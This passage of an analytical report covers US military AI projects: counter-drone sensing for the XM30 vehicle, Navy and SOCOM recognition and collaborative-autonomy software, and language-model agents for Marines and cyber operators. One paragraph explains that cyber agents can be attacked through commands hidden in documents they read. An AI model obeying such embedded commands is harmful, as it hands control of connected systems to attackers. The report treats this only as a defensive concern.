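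A weapon that usually fails can still do most of the damage if the attacker sends enough of them. Suppose that three in ten drones get through and that three in ten hits destroy the vehicle. One drone then has a 9 percent chance of destroying it. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of ten drones succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.09)¹⁰ ≈ 61 percent

If earlier warning let the crew stop half of the drones that would otherwise get through, each drone's chance of getting through would fall to 4.5 percent, and the chance that at least one of ten would get through would fall to about 37 percent. So even a mediocre detector may be worth having if the crew can act on its alerts.

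The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think drones could make armored vehicles obsolete, while others think new defenses can keep them useful. The Army's plan for the XM30 makes sense only if the second group is right.

### Four ways to find a small drone

A first-person-view drone is often no wider than a dinner tray. It can fly below treetop height, so a sensor on the ground has to pick it out against branches, buildings and hillsides, and may not have a clear line of sight until the drone is close. Birds are especially easy to confuse with drones because many are about the same size and fly at similar speeds. Four types of sensor are used against drones, each with a different weakness.

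| Method | What it picks up | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Echoes of radio waves that it sends out | Measures distance and speed, by day or night | Small drones return weak echoes, and the enemy can detect the radar's own signal |
| Radio-frequency detection | Radio signals between the drone and its pilot | Long range, and gives off no signal of its own | Misses drones that use no radio link |
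| Acoustic detection | The noise of motors and propellers | Can work when trees block the view | Short range, and engine noise drowns out the drone |
| Cameras, visible or infrared | Light or heat | Can show what the object is | Need a clear view and measure distance poorly |

A radar's maximum range falls slowly as targets get smaller, because it depends on the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects radio waves. If a light aircraft has a cross-section of 1 square meter and a small drone 0.01, the aircraft's is 100 times larger, but the fourth root of 100 is only about 3.2. A radar that could find the aircraft at 10 kilometers could therefore find the drone at roughly 3, provided it had a clear view.

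The bigger problem is clutter, the unwanted echoes from things like the ground and leaves. A radar normally separates a moving object from the ground by its speed, but the ground also appears to move when the radar is on a moving vehicle, and leaves move in the wind. Software can also look for the rapid flicker that spinning propellers add to an echo, which differs from the slower beat of a bird's wings, but this works less well as the echo gets weaker.

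Radio-frequency detection has a simpler flaw, which is that some drones now give off no radio signal. They trail a thin optical fiber that carries the pilot's commands and the video. The Army is clearly aware of these drones. *Army-industry collaboration advances counter-UAS technology* (Feeney, 2026) shows one carrying a spool of fiber at an Army counter-drone event. A drone that steers itself on the final approach can also do without a radio link.

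Microphones would not work well on an XM30 because the engine and tracks are noisy and sound travels slowly. Sound takes about 2.9 seconds to travel 1,000 meters, and a drone flying at 100 km/h moves about 80 meters in that time, so the sound would come from where the drone had been. Microphones would be more useful when the vehicle is standing still on battery power.

The wider a camera's view, the less detail it captures. At 1,000 meters, a camera with a 60-degree view and an image 4,000 pixels wide covers a strip about 1,150 meters wide. A drone 30 centimeters across takes up roughly one pixel of that image, and no software can reliably tell a one-pixel drone from a bird. If the camera zooms in to a 6-degree view, the same drone is about 11 pixels wide, which gives the software some detail to analyze, but seeing in every direction at once would take 60 such cameras.

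The usual solution is to combine sensors. A radar or wide-angle camera detects movement, and a zoom camera turns toward it to identify the object. L3Harris, one of Rheinmetall's partners on the Lynx, has demonstrated a camera system with the software company Shield AI. According to Defense Advancement's *New AI System Enhances Counter-Drone Capabilities*, the system detected drones faster and farther away than existing technology, even when buildings or clouds partly hid them. These are the companies' own claims, and nothing indicates that the Lynx will carry the system.

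### Twelve to thirty-six seconds

If a drone flies straight at the vehicle, the time available to the crew is the drone's distance divided by its speed. A drone covers about 28 meters a second at 100 km/h and about 42 at 150 km/h.

| Distance at which the sensors spot the drone | Time left at 100 km/h | Time left at 150 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 meters | 36 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 500 meters | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
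| 250 meters | 9 seconds | 6 seconds |

The crew cannot use all of this time. The software needs several images in a row to identify a drone with reasonable confidence, a weapon takes time to turn and fire, and the crew wants to hit the drone well before it arrives. If they aim to stop it at least 100 meters away, the 12 seconds shrink to 9.6. If the software then takes one second, turning the weapon takes two and firing takes one, a person has less than six seconds to look at the screen and decide.

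By the same calculation, a crew that needs 20 seconds between the first alert and hitting a drone flying at 150 km/h has to spot it about 930 meters away. In woodland or a town, the drone may not be visible at even half that distance.

AI sensors would probably help most by spotting drones earlier, because software can watch every direction continuously and a crew of two can't. A soldier who happens to notice a fast drone at 250 meters has six seconds before it arrives, and sensors that reliably find it at 500 meters would double that time. Delays in the software would reduce the gain, because the drone flies 42 meters closer every second.

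A crew has 12 seconds for a single fast drone that comes into view at 500 meters. If three appear together, it has an average of four seconds for each. People in the overload experiment needed about 12 seconds per object, although they were working through a decision tree, which takes longer than glancing at a picture of a drone.

How much the crew should leave to the software depends on the response. Warning nearby soldiers, closing the hatches or driving under trees does little harm if the suspected drone turns out to be a crow, so the software could trigger a warning without a crew member's approval. It could also turn the gun toward the suspected drone while a crew member checks the image, which would save seconds and leave the decision to fire with the crew. But a gun that fires by itself could shoot at birds, hit people in the line of fire or destroy friendly drones. US units fly many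 drones, and the XM30 may launch some itself. Both sides in Ukraine have flown the same commercial models, so recognizing a drone's type is not enough to establish whose it is.

Armies already accept automatic firing when there is no time for a person to decide. An active protection system, which the XM30 is also meant to have, detects and intercepts incoming anti-tank weapons. A rocket fired from 200 meters away can arrive in about a second, which is too soon for a person to approve the interception. Drones are slower, and with 36 seconds a person can decide what to do about each one. With 12 seconds, a person can perhaps confirm or veto what the software proposes, but may not have time even for that against a group of fast drones. Pentagon policy allows some automatic defense of crewed vehicles.

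Frequent false alarms from birds could also lead the crew to ignore real alerts. The XM30 program can find out how soldiers react. GAO reports that soldiers generally try out the designs about every six months and give each contractor feedback, and that officials plan more sessions on the turret and controls.

### The likely supplier and the missing weapon

The Army's project probably first became public through a contract announced on April 10, 2025. The XM30 program office hired Duality AI, a California simulation company, to support work on AI Target Detection and Recognition (AiTDR). According to Army Technology, the system is meant to detect and recognize drones to protect the people aboard a vehicle. No source states that AiTDR is the project in GAO's survey, but the vehicle and the task are the same, and GAO sent its questionnaire two months after the announcement.

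Duality AI supplies training data from its Falcon software, which simulates places, drones and the sensors that observe them. The Army Research Laboratory and Project Linchpin, the Army's program for developing and delivering machine learning, use the simulated sensor data to build the recognition model, according to Unmanned Airspace's *US Army to use Duality AI digital twin platform to develop C-UAS*. The developers can vary the drone's type and speed, the weather and the terrain. Army Recognition's *US Army Integrates AI Powered Onboard Anti-Drone System into XM30* describes a first phase meant to produce a model that works in simulation, followed by rounds of refinement.

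Simulation is partly suited to this problem because nobody has thousands of real recordings of attack drones approaching an XM30, which hasn't yet been built in large numbers. A simulator also labels every image automatically and correctly, and it can add a new enemy drone within days of its first appearance. But a model can learn the simulator's quirks, and imitation infrared images helped Eker and colleagues' vehicle detector less than real ones did. Success in the first phase would therefore be weak evidence that the system works on a muddy vehicle in fog.

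It is also unclear whether the software would go on the Wolf or the Lynx. The two may well carry different cameras, and a change of camera can make recognition software less accurate. The Army owns the open technical standard for connecting equipment to the XM30, which should make the software easier to install on either design, but it would still have to be retrained or at least retested for each.

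RIA describes the sensors only as planned, and GAO's July assessment of the XM30 mentions neither AI nor drone detection. The assessment does mention "additive software" that the program is developing separately from the basic vehicle software, which may include AiTDR. If so, the prototypes now at Fort Hood could go through their trials without AiTDR. There appears to be no public information on the kind of sensor, its detection range, its false-alarm rate, any field test results or when the Army expects to install the system.

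The XM30 might not be able to shoot down the drones it finds. The Congressional Research Service wrote in October 2026 that it was "not clear" whether the vehicle would have its own counter-drone capability, and suggested that Congress look into it. A vehicle with sensors alone could warn its crew and nearby units, but it would depend on others to destroy the drone.

The Army has several candidates for that job. The U.S. Army's *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability* describes aiming software that lets a remotely operated weapon hit small drones while the vehicle is moving. The software works with feeds from the vehicle's sensors, so a detector like AiTDR could in principle supply it with targets. Developments Today's *The Pentagon wants faster decisions against small drones* describes a separate Pentagon project to tell drones from birds and shorten the time between seeing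 a small drone and shooting it down.

Another vehicle could shoot down drones instead. BAE Systems has put a 30mm gun and a drone-detecting radar on the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle, which the Army already uses. Polygon Journal's *BAE Systems Delivers its self-funded AMPV "Drone Killer" to the Army* reports that the company built this version in ten months with its own money, and that soldiers of the 1st Cavalry Division have trained with it since April 2026. The same division is receiving the XM30 prototypes, so the Army could test whether an escort can protect the XM30 or whether each vehicle needs its own drone defense.

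## How would AI guide drones at sea and let different drones work together?

The Army wants recognition software to protect soldiers from enemy drones. The Navy and Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which trains and equips American commandos, want to put such software on their own drones, and their two projects overlap. A small aircraft and an uncrewed boat can observe the same ship from different places, but they can help each other only if both can recognize the ship and describe it in terms the other's software can read.

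### Which vessels the Navy means

RIA Novosti describes the Navy's project in one sentence and doesn't specify the vessels or the Navy's "partners". The Russian wording covers both surface boats and underwater vehicles, and the partners could be companies, allied navies or another part of the Pentagon.

SOCOM is a plausible partner. David Breede, its deputy director of acquisition, told a conference in May 2026 that work on linking military systems was moving very slowly. He gave the example of putting one target-recognition algorithm on both a small drone and an uncrewed surface vessel so that they could share what they find, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Collaborative autonomy’ development not moving fast enough for SOCOM* (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside PEO-TIS* reports that Navy laboratories handle some of SOCOM's maritime purchasing. But neither article mentions the project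 in GAO's survey.

The Navy has a wide range of craft that could use the software. At the small end are portable, expendable boats for jobs such as gathering intelligence and supporting commandos, according to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. MITRE also says the Navy aims for up to 40 percent of its fleet to be uncrewed by 2050. In July 2025, shortly before becoming the Navy's top officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle favored a medium-sized vessel that many shipyards could build cheaply and called the planned large one "unaffordable", in written answers to senators quoted by The Cipher Brief. Recognition is harder for a small boat, which lacks a medium vessel's room for a tall mast and a powerful computer.

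### A camera close to the water

The curve of the Earth limits how far a camera near the water can see. In clear air and on a calm sea, the greatest distance at which a camera can see the top of an object is roughly

distance in kilometers ≈ 3.57 × (√camera height + √object height)

with both heights in meters. The table applies this to a boat and a drone.

| Camera | Small boat, 1 m high | Cargo ship, 25 m high |
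|---|---|---|
| On an uncrewed boat, 3 m above the water | 10 km | 24 km |
| On a drone, 100 m above the water | 39 km | 54 km |

The drone can see a small boat from about four times as far away, which is a good reason to have the two work together. Recognition usually fails well before these limits. The wide-angle camera from the XM30 example would show a 10-meter boat at 10 kilometers as three or four pixels.

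Zooming in helps less at sea than on land because the camera moves with the boat carrying it. When the camera is zoomed in to a 6-degree view, a target in the middle of the picture disappears if the boat tilts by more than 3 degrees, unless a stabilized mount corrects for the motion. Waves also hide small boats for seconds at a time. When a hidden boat reappears, the tracking software may count it as a second boat, an error engineers call track splitting.

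Sunlight on the water creates bright, moving patches, and breaking waves can look like a small boat's wake. A thermal camera avoids some of these problems, but it also picks up reflections of the sky, and salt spray can dry on any lens. The background at sea is fairly plain compared with woodland or a town, so a large ship is easy to detect in good weather.

Deciding whether the ship is a legitimate target is much harder, because most vessels in a busy strait are civilian. International rules require most large ships to broadcast their identity and position by radio, and software can compare those broadcasts with the camera images. But many fishing boats carry no transmitter and warships can switch theirs off, so a vessel that sends no signal may or may not be a threat. Smugglers can also send false data.

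### What SOCOM asks of recognition software

SOCOM's requirements give the best public picture of what the military expects from this software at sea, though they may differ from the Navy's. They come from its Unmanned Systems Autonomy and Interoperability program (UxSAI), which also runs CHAOS. SOFWERX's *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems* (2025), a call for proposals from the hub that connects SOCOM with companies, opens by stating that computer vision "rarely performs as intended" and lists missed detections and wrong labels as the results.

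The program asked for software that could handle visible and infrared images at sea in varying weather. It wanted precision and recall both above 85 percent. (Recall is another name for the detection rate.) It also wanted a score above 85 percent on F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Because precision falls when targets are rare, a program that meets these requirements in a test could still produce mostly false alarms at sea. In a test with 100 hostile and 100 harmless vessels, software with 85 percent precision and recall would find 85 of the hostile vessels and wrongly flag 15 of the harmless ones. At the same error rates, in a strait with 10 hostile vessels among 1,000, it would find eight or nine and raise nearly 150 false alarms, for a precision of about 5 percent. The 85 percent requirement therefore means little unless the test uses a mix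 of vessels similar to that at sea. SOCOM can check for this problem because its evaluators also planned to measure the false-alarm rate directly, along with track splitting.

A hundred proposals arrived, and 12 companies briefed the program in October 2025, according to SOFWERX's *Computer Vision Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems Assessment Event* (2025). The program then tested companies' models itself and planned to make a final choice in early January 2026, followed by about a year of joint development. SOFWERX's account includes no scores.

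Training images are another bottleneck. SOFWERX's *Synthetic Data Generation for Computer Vision (CV) Model Development* describes collecting them by hand as expensive, limited, and unable to capture rare events or secret enemy equipment. UxSAI is therefore seeking a supplier of artificial video. Competing companies must deliver 30-second clips at 30 frames a second, with a box around every object and a description of conditions such as light and rain. One of the tests is to train recognition models on the clips and measure how well the models do, which is a better test than asking whether the video looks realistic.

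### Why the processing has to happen on board

A boat far from shore may have only a slow or unreliable radio link, which an enemy can jam or use to locate the boat. It therefore makes sense to analyze images on the boat and send only the results. Compressed high-definition video takes about 5 million bits per second, while a report with an object's position, label, confidence score and time might take 800 bits. Ten such reports a second need 8,000 bits, about 1/600 as much as the video.

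SOCOM favors this approach. Its chief systems engineer for tactical information systems told companies in 2026 that the aim was to send forward "the least amount of data required to make a decision", according to Inside Unmanned Systems.

Some decisions require more data than others. A label and a position may be enough to send another drone for a closer look. Someone deciding whether to attack would want to see the picture, and even a small cropped image of 20 kilobytes takes 20 seconds to send over a link of 8,000 bits per second. If the link fails, nobody ashore can correct a wrong label, and the boat can do only what its earlier orders and the rules on autonomous weapons allow.

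The same weak links make the software hard to update. SOCOM wants to send new recognition models to drones by radio even when the connection keeps dropping out. Otherwise, a boat that meets an unfamiliar type of vessel would have to wait until it returned to port for an update.

### What CHAOS is and who is building it

SOCOM wants to run drones from different makers on shared software called CHAOS, the Collaborative Heterogeneous Autonomy Operations Software. The government owns the core version, or "baseline", according to a notice to industry that Soldier Systems republished as *SOFWERX – UxSAI Mission Autonomy Systems Assessment Event*. Companies are to supply mission autonomy software that plugs into it. This software decides where each drone goes and what it does there, while the drone's own controls keep it flying or afloat.

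SOCOM complains that manufacturers tend to sell the drone, its controls and its mission software as a single package. The command then depends on the manufacturer for every change, and packages from different companies may not work together. SOCOM therefore wants its own staff to be able to configure and maintain the new software. This should make it easier to switch suppliers, but it also leaves the command responsible for integrating all the parts.

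In the autumn of 2026, the core of CHAOS existed, but SOCOM had not yet chosen the mission autonomy software that would let the drones plan together. Companies had until early September to offer their software, and SOCOM planned to make its final choice in December and then develop the winning products further, according to DefenseScoop's *SOCOM planning to test new mission autonomy software for unmanned systems program*.

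It is not clear who wrote the core. Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software, may be involved. DefenseScoop's *SOCOM awards Anduril $86M contract for autonomy software integration* describes a three-year contract to help SOCOM integrate, test and deploy both commercial and government-owned mission autonomy software. CHAOS fits that description, but the article does not mention it.

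The Navy has a project with the same acronym as SOCOM's software. A photo caption in *NIWC Atlantic Works on CHAOS* (Bullinger, 2025) describes a Coordinated Hardware Agnostic Operating System that a Navy center in South Carolina is developing to let quadcopters and robotic dogs coordinate as a swarm. The caption does not link the two projects.

### Common messages and a shared picture

CHAOS is meant to provide what Breede called "collaborative autonomy," in which several uncrewed vehicles share information and divide up a job with little human direction. SOCOM has wanted this for years. Defense One's *‘Collaborative, Portable Autonomy’ Is the Future of AI for Special Operations* (2022) reported that special operators said they needed networked sensors and drones that could work together against a strong enemy.

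The vehicles first need a common set of messages. If manufacturers encode an order such as "hold position" differently, software written for one boat will not work on another. The Navy therefore uses the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA), a standard for the connections between a vessel's autonomy software and the rest of its equipment. A briefing by PEO USC (2024), the Navy office for uncrewed vessels and small warships, lists example messages. Some report on or control thrusters, lights and cameras, while others order the vessel to drift, keep its station or follow a racetrack-shaped loop. If every boat accepts the same messages, the Navy can replace the autonomy software without rebuilding the boat.

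UMAA covers the connections on board a vessel, so it is not enough to make a boat and an aircraft work together. In the Naval Postgraduate School thesis *Developing a Framework for Unmanned Autonomous Vehicle Collaborative Autonomy*, Callahan (2025) finds that the Navy is expanding its use of uncrewed vehicles but still has no unifying design for autonomy.

The vehicles also have to combine their sightings into a shared picture. If an aerial drone and a boat each report a vessel, and the two positions are 300 meters apart, there may be two vessels or one vessel reported at different times. A vessel moving at 20 knots covers about 300 meters in 30 seconds. The software can distinguish these cases only if each report includes the time and the likely error in the position.

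Sharing can also make the group's estimates too confident. Suppose that hostile and harmless vessels are equally common, and that one drone's sighting makes it 80 percent likely that a vessel is hostile. A second, independent sighting of the same quality would raise the figure to 94 percent. But if the second report is only the first one passed on by another drone, the figure should stay at 80 percent. Software that doesn't record where each report came from will wrongly raise it.

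Running the same algorithm on a drone and a boat, as Breede wants, has a similar drawback. It makes sharing simple, but two copies of one program tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. One model may also struggle with both viewpoints, as Liezenga and colleagues' detector did after extra training on aerial footage.

### Dividing the work

Next, the group has to decide which drone does what. For example, two drones might have two areas to search. The table shows how many minutes each drone needs to reach and search each area.

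| | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 6 |
| Drone B | 5 | 12 |

If drone A takes its nearest area, area 1, drone B must take area 2, and the total work is 4 + 12 = 16 minutes. If A takes area 2 and B takes area 1, the total is 6 + 5 = 11 minutes. The search also ends after 6 minutes instead of 12, because the drones work at the same time.

The drones can find the better division by comparing how much longer each would need for area 2 than for area 1. Drone A would need 2 more minutes and drone B would need 7 more, so B gets area 1. In some systems, the vehicles exchange these numbers like bids in an auction, so no central computer has to assign the jobs. This example illustrates the general method, but SOCOM has not published how CHAOS divides tasks, and it may do so quite differently.

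With two drones, a person could work out the best pairing of drones and areas by hand. With ten drones and ten areas there are about 3.6 million possible pairings, and with twenty of each there are more than two quintillion. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s how to find the best one without trying them all. The bigger obstacles are that the times are estimates, which wind, waves or an enemy can make wrong within minutes, and that someone has to choose the goal. Minimizing the total time saves fuel, but finishing as early as possible may matter more if the drones are chasing something, and the two goals sometimes require different plans.

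### When the link fails

In the example, area 1 is the better choice for both drones. If jamming stops them from exchanging bids, both may go there, leaving area 2 unsearched. One remedy is to give each drone a fallback plan before launch. But if drone B receives nothing from A, it can't determine whether A is still searching area 2 or has crashed. Waiting may leave area 2 unsearched, while going there may waste 12 minutes repeating A's work. Designers usually set a time limit, after which B treats A as lost.

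In its notice, SOCOM asks for software that copes with this by planning locally and passing messages directly between drones, so that losing any one control station would not stop the group. But the group is harder to supervise, because a drone out of contact cannot receive an order to turn back. A drone acting on outdated information might only waste a few minutes repeating a search, but it could also attack and kill the wrong people.

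Breede, quoted in Military Embedded Systems, said that over 20 years American forces came to depend on a full connection with higher headquarters, and that sending out a fully autonomous system means trusting it "even when you can't see" it at work. That trust would have to come from tests with the communication links deliberately cut, including tests in which one drone fails and the others have to detect the failure.

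### Tests and accidents in 2025 and 2026

The Navy has published few results from such tests. In April 2026, its forces for Latin America and the Caribbean held an exercise at Key West, Florida, that combined crewed ships with uncrewed systems and AI. Sailors loaded weapons onto a Tsunami, an uncrewed surface vessel. According to a Navy photo caption in Inside Unmanned Systems, the force successfully found, tracked and engaged captured drug boats. That shows the sequence from search to attack can work, but the caption doesn't include how many attempts failed or how much of the recognition the software did. Captured boats are also easier targets than boats whose crews are trying to escape.

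Reuters reported in August 2025 that an uncrewed boat had stalled during a Navy test off California, and that a second one had rammed it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier test, an uncrewed boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters traced both accidents to human error and software failures, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. Common interfaces like those of UMAA and CHAOS address such communication failures, though a standard message format does not guarantee that the software on either side responds correctly.

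The Navy's organization also caused delays. GAO's *Navy’s Robotic Autonomous Systems*, the public version of a classified audit, notes that the Navy plans to spend billions of dollars on the underlying technology. Navy officials told the auditors that nobody had formally settled who was responsible for what, which led to inefficiency and confusion. GAO warned that unless senior leaders acted quickly, the Navy risked failing to meet the fleet's urgent needs.

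Part of that criticism is out of date because GAO's findings describe the Navy as of March 2025. Late that year, the Navy created a single office for robotic and autonomous systems. The office took over about 200 projects from 25 program offices, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO: U.S. Navy's Unmanned Systems Programs Needed Restructuring*. One manager can now insist on common software across those projects, but it is too early to tell whether the boats work better as a result.

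### From Replicator to Autonomous Warfare Command

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, later chose Anduril and two other companies to supply software for coordinating hundreds or thousands of uncrewed craft.

The Pentagon's Replicator program missed its target, reportedly fielding hundreds of systems rather than thousands by August 2025. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, writes that the program had persistent problems with quality and with making the systems work together. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for Replicator's successor, an office under SOCOM. That is about 240 times the $225.9 million the office had committed the year before. DroneXL accepts that the war in Ukraine has shown the value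 of cheap drones, but doubts that the office has enough contracting staff or testing facilities to spend so much responsibly in a year.

Funding was also uncertain. SOFX's *Pentagon Requests $75 Billion for Drones, but $53.6 Billion Hinges on Reconciliation* (2026) reported in April that most of the drone request depended on reconciliation, a budget procedure separate from the yearly spending bills.

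On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

Under an internal memo of November 30, the command is to begin operating on October 1, 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7. The Pentagon also wants to consult Congress by the end of December about giving the command its own purchasing powers. A new command of this kind needs Congress's authorization, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing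 powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

If the command gets those powers, it could help projects like CHAOS by refusing to buy any drone that doesn't accept a common set of messages. The command could also delay these projects, because SOCOM and the Navy have their own drone offices and would have to work out who decides what. The milestones Vincent lists concern the commander, legal powers, guidance to the forces and careers in robotics, but they don't include a date for common software.

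## What are the AI agents for Marines and cyber operators meant to do?

The Marine Corps is testing whether a group of AI agents can help officers who lose contact with headquarters. These officers need more flexible help than a drone, which can follow a plan loaded before launch if it loses its radio link. Cyber Command, which defends the military's networks and runs its operations in cyberspace, wants agents because its operators' data comes from many different sources. Both projects appear to depend on language models.

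### From predicting words to carrying out tasks

A language model is a neural network that splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The convoy needs more", the token "fuel" might get a probability of 40 percent, "time" 15 percent and "violins" almost nothing. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers train the model on a vast amount of writing, adjusting the model's numbers so that the real next token gets a higher probability. They then train it further on examples of good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it.

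This procedure does not guarantee that a likely sentence is true. A model with no record of how much fuel a platoon has left may still produce a plausible figure, an error known as hallucination.

An agent reduces this problem by surrounding the model with ordinary software that can look things up and act. The model writes a request for the fuel report, and the software retrieves the report and gives it to the model, which then continues. Air University's *Inaugural Marine Corps AI Fellowship Advances Workforce Applications* describes, for example, a corporal in a battalion maintenance facility who wants to build a language-model tool with an "agentic shell" to help with maintenance paperwork.

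The Marine Corps has not published how its battlefield agents work, but most agents follow a similar cycle. Suppose the commander of 120 Marines, out of contact with headquarters, asks an agent whether they can hold their position for another 36 hours.

1. The agent takes the request and splits it into smaller questions, one of them about water.
2. It fetches data from the unit's own computer, which lists 900 liters in store.
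3. It proposes a next step, which is to compare the store with what the Marines will drink.
4. It uses a tool, in this case a calculator. At 6 liters per person per day, the unit drinks 720 liters a day, so the water lasts 30 hours.
5. It reports to the commander that the water will run out six hours early, and shows the figures behind that answer.

A harder question may take dozens of such steps, and any of them can go wrong. If each step has a 95 percent chance of being right and nobody catches the mistakes, a series of ten steps will be entirely right only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Agents can often detect a failed step and repeat it, but an outdated water report is harder to catch because the calculation still runs normally and gives a wrong answer.

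### A staff for units that lack one

According to RIA, the Marines' network of agents is for battalions and smaller units in fast combat, when resources are short and there is no link to command. A battalion has several hundred Marines and a staff that includes intelligence and supply specialists. A company has far fewer specialists, and a platoon has almost none. These smaller units normally get expert advice from headquarters, so losing the link cuts them off from that advice as well as from new orders.

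RIA doesn't explain what "network" means. It could mean several agents with separate jobs, such as tracking supplies or summarizing reports of the enemy. Dividing the work makes each agent easier to test. But if all the agents run on the same language model, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, as with a drone and a boat that share one recognition program.

RIA's Russian text describes the agents as helping people make decisions, while Sputnik's Chinese text describes the Marine Corps as using AI to make decisions without orders from above. The summary in GAO's report doesn't show which description is right, because the details are in appendix I.

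The two accounts are closer than they first appear. Sputnik's sentence describes the Marine Corps using AI, so read literally, it leaves the decision with people. A more important difference is that RIA describes a unit that has lost its communications link, while Sputnik describes one without orders. A company whose radio fails at noon still has that morning's orders, and its commander is expected to keep pursuing the purpose of those orders. "Without orders" suggests that the unit, or even the software, is acting on its own authority.

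Marine Corps policy makes RIA's version more likely. *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers the development, deployment and use of language models throughout the service. As Breaking Defense reported, it urges leaders to let Marines try the tools but tells users to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". Software that made tactical decisions by itself would break that rule. This evidence is indirect, since the guidance predates the Pentagon's 2026 strategy and a later order may have changed it.

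The Marine Corps is also looking for other uses. In March 2026 it held a four-day workshop on generative and agentic AI at Quantico, Virginia. One aim was to collect ideas from operational units, according to the slides in the U.S. Marine Corps' *USMC Gen and Agentic AI Workshop Day 2* (2026). The Pentagon's larger Agent Network project is supposed to give commanders options within seconds, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*. No public source connects it to the Marines' project in GAO's survey.

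### Carrying the model into the field

Most people reach a large language model over the internet, and the model itself runs in a data center. A unit without a link has to bring the model along. The memory this takes depends on how many adjustable numbers the model contains and how precisely the computer stores each one:

memory in bytes = number of adjustable numbers × bits per number ÷ 8

A computer must normally read all of those numbers from memory once for each token it writes, which limits its speed. The table assumes a portable computer that reads 100 gigabytes (GB) per second.

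| Numbers in the model | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Top speed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 25 tokens per second |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | about 3 tokens per second |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 0.2 tokens per second |

A 3,000-word plan is about 4,000 tokens. The smallest model in the table could write it in under three minutes, and the middle one would need about 23. The largest would not fit on an ordinary portable computer. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 saves memory but rounds the numbers, which can make the answers somewhat worse. Many recent large models use only some of their numbers for each token, which makes them faster, but the computer still has to hold the whole model.

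Battery capacity is another limit. A computer that draws 100 watts continuously uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. If one battery pack holds 0.3 kilowatt-hours, somebody has to carry or recharge eight packs a day.

The Marine Corps already has hardware designed for such conditions. It describes a prototype command computer that is small but powerful, can run many applications and works with degraded communications. Some operational units have received it. The Marine Corps also says that during Ivy Sting, an exercise with the Army, a Marine team worked on giving lower-level units access to Maven Smart System data when links were weak or absent. *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (Tucker, 2026) describes software from Ditto, which the company says can build a network from whatever connections a customer has. The Marines' agents might not use any of this technology.

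Better local networks would let a platoon share fresh information with nearby units, but not with a headquarters it can't reach. After a few hours without that contact, an agent may be working with old positions and supply counts, so it should report the age of each important fact along with its answer.

### One interface for cyber operators

Cyber Command is developing a system with Johns Hopkins University whose main feature is a single language-model interface for data from different sources. RIA's short description of the system doesn't specify whether the agents are for defensive operations, offensive ones or both.

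A single interface is useful in defensive work, for example, when an analyst wants to know whether a strange login at one base is related to an alarm at another. The records may be in several databases, each with its own format and search commands. With a language-model interface, the analyst could type the question in plain English. Agents would search each database, and the model would combine the results. The analyst could check the answer quickly if the interface also showed the original records.

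Public information about the Army's own cyber agents is more specific. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reports that an Army task force has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, with roles including network analysts and analytic support. Cyber Protection Teams defend networks. According to TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions*, the Army's agents work under human supervision, and commanders decide which risks to leave to machines.

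Another Army project, Griffin, is meant to produce agents that read network sensor data and take defensive actions automatically. This requires more trust than an interface that only answers questions, because an agent that can block accounts could misread a log and lock out legitimate users during an operation, as well as mislead an analyst. Requiring a person to approve each action would prevent some of these mistakes but give an intruder more time.

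Adversaries can also target the agents. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," an Army official said in Lawrence's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026). Agents are vulnerable partly because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so it may treat a command hidden in a document as if it came from the user. Cyber Command's idea of bringing many sources together could increase the damage, because an attacker who took control of the interface might reach all of them. Developers can limit what each agent can read and do, though every limit also makes the agent less useful.

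### What language models leave out of a plan

The best recent test of military planning by language models is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026). It comes from Scale AI, which also sells AI to the Pentagon, and its partner Data Machines. *MA-Bench* tested 20 models on mission analysis, an early planning step in which a staff works out what it has to do, what it knows, what it is assuming and what could go wrong, before anyone proposes a solution.

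Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents of the kind a real staff would receive. The documents included some unconfirmed reports and contradictory figures. For each crisis, each model wrote several briefs of up to 3,000 words. The experts also drew up 1,257 requirements, such as a conclusion for a brief to reach or a mistake to avoid, and another language model checked the briefs against this list. On a sample that four military planners also graded, it agreed with the planners' majority 78 percent of the time.

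The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the requirements right. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, success depended heavily on how much reasoning a requirement called for:

| What the model had to do | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Report something stated in one document | 58% |
| Combine facts from several documents | 49% |
| Infer a judgment that no document stated | 33% |

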